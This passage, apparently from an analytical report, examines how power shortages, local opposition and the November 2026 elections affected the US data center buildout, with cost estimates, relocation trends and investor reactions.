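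Access to electricity is the biggest obstacle to the buildout, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. Proposed projects that still need power add up to about 600 GW, while utilities have signed agreements for only 183 GW. Transformers that connect power plants to the grid take an average of more than three years to arrive.

These shortages can hide the effect of opposition. If a developer has to wait three years for grid equipment, a six-month zoning dispute during the wait may not delay the opening. But if the developer won't order the equipment until it has zoning approval, the dispute adds six months, and possibly more if other customers get ahead of it in the queue.

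Forecasters don't seem to expect opposition to stop the growth. Goldman Sachs projected in May that data centers' share of peak summer electricity demand would rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. In July, the research firm BloombergNEF nearly doubled its forecast for data centers' power demand despite the backlash, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Both forecasts came before the November elections, though, and even fast growth can be slower than it would have been without opposition.

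### Lost, postponed or moved

A blocked project is a loss to the country only if nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere. Developers often pursue several sites at once, so a rejection may remove one that the company would have dropped anyway. Tract found another site in Arizona within three months of withdrawing from its first one.

Large companies prepare for some projects to fail. In September, Oracle executives told investors that they didn't assume every project would arrive on time and that they had backup options, Herrera reported. Baron Fung of the market research firm Dell'Oro Group expected companies to move some projects and pay more of the costs, but thought overall progress would continue.

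Construction has shifted toward newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas, which had 77% of the capacity under construction in mid-2026, up from 64% at the end of 2025, according to JLL. *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes most of this shift to the search for electricity and land. The average wait for a grid connection in the older markets can exceed four years. Easier permits also attract developers to the newer markets, so opposition may have pushed some projects out of places like Northern Virginia, but many would probably have left anyway.

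Developers that move can still face opposition. In Ohio, one of the markets that have gained most, voters in at least 14 municipalities approved bans or other restrictions in November. Voters in Piqua recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's project.

Some data centers are easier to relocate than others. A company can train an AI model almost anywhere with cheap power, chips and enough land. Answering users' questions often works better closer to the users, and customers such as banks or government agencies may need their data kept in a particular place. PwC estimates that about 30% of computing work has some local requirement. A developer could therefore move a rejected training campus from Virginia to West Texas without much loss, but would find it harder to replace a site that serves customers around Washington, DC.

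Some projects have gone abroad, though it isn't clear that local opposition is the reason. Meta is building a $13 billion data center north of Edmonton in Alberta, Canada, and Amazon has a $4.3 billion campus near Calgary. Their combined value equals about a quarter of the $68 billion. CBRE attributes Alberta's appeal to cheap natural gas, inexpensive land, low taxes and rules that let companies generate their own power. North America's share of the world's data center proposals fell in early 2026, which could reflect a move overseas or faster growth in demand in other countries.

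Nobody appears to have traced how many of Data Center Watch's blocked projects reappeared elsewhere, but a rough calculation gives some idea of how much capacity the country could have lost to opposition. At $10 million per megawatt, the 45 projects come to about 6.8 GW. If 28% of that was blocked, as in the first report, opponents blocked about 1.9 GW in the quarter. A year at that pace would come to 7.6 GW, or about a ninth of the capacity JLL found under construction. The real loss would be smaller if some of the blocked projects moved or were never going to be built, but larger if many of the delayed ones eventually fail.

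The cost of a delay depends on how much the developer has already spent. In the second quarter, one developer sold $5.7 billion of bonds at a yield of 6.25% to pay for a campus in Indiana. At that rate, a company that had borrowed $1 billion would pay about $62 million in interest for a year in which it couldn't build. But a company in a zoning dispute usually hasn't borrowed that much yet. It may have only an option on the land and some bills from lawyers and engineers, so a year's delay would cost it much less, not counting the rent or computing power it would have had sooner.

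Opposition doesn't seem to have made construction more expensive so far. Wood Mackenzie found that costs per megawatt fell in the first quarter of 2026, continuing a decline that began at the end of 2025. New taxes may do more to raise running costs. Virginia began charging data centers $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on July 1, according to CBRE. A 100 MW site running at full load would pay about $9.6 million a year, or roughly 1% of what it cost to build. A hyperscaler can afford that, but it might choose another state if the sites are otherwise equal.

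### How investors treated the risk

Lenders showed little concern about opposition in the first half of 2026. Companies issued $250 billion of bonds related to AI, and JLL expected construction to lead to more than $700 billion of long-term borrowing over the next 30 months. Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone got $16 billion in construction financing for their campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where the township board had at first refused to rezone the land. Lenders apparently didn't mind earlier opposition once a project had its approvals and a tenant.

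Share prices dropped sharply in the fall, but the decline began before the elections. At the end of October, investors were already worried that AI spending was using up technology companies' cash, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had just lost about $1 trillion in value.

In the midterm elections on November 3, voters backed almost all the local measures against data centers. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

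Two days later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its recent high, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia fell 9% during the day and its rival AMD fell 15%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

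The timing suggests that the elections were part of the cause, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) and *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* (CBS News, 2026) both linked the sell-off to the backlash against data centers. But investors had already worried for months about expensive borrowing and a possible bubble in AI stocks (*A brutal sell-off for AI stocks*, Seattle DJC, 2026). The elections may have given nervous shareholders a reason to sell.

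Fear of local opposition alone also doesn't quite explain the pattern of losses. If new data centers become harder to approve, existing ones and sites with permits should become more valuable, because customers will have fewer alternatives. Yet shares of Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, which develop or run data centers, each fell more than 14%. Investors may have thought these companies couldn't grow without new sites, or they may have been more worried about financing and demand.

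A more useful estimate, from analysts at the bank UBS, is that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028, a year far enough away for decisions made in 2026 and 2027 to matter. That capacity could still open on time, though, and much depends on whether the new governors impose the restrictions they supported.

Opposition could slow the buildout most in Texas, where developers have announced more than 96 GW of data centers, about 29% of all the planned US capacity that Wood Mackenzie tracks. Assuming $10 million per megawatt, that is about 14 times the capacity of the 45 projects stalled in the second quarter. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on halting data center development until lawmakers add protections. Such a moratorium could delay far more construction than all of the second quarter's local disputes combined, though many of the Texas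 proposals are speculative.
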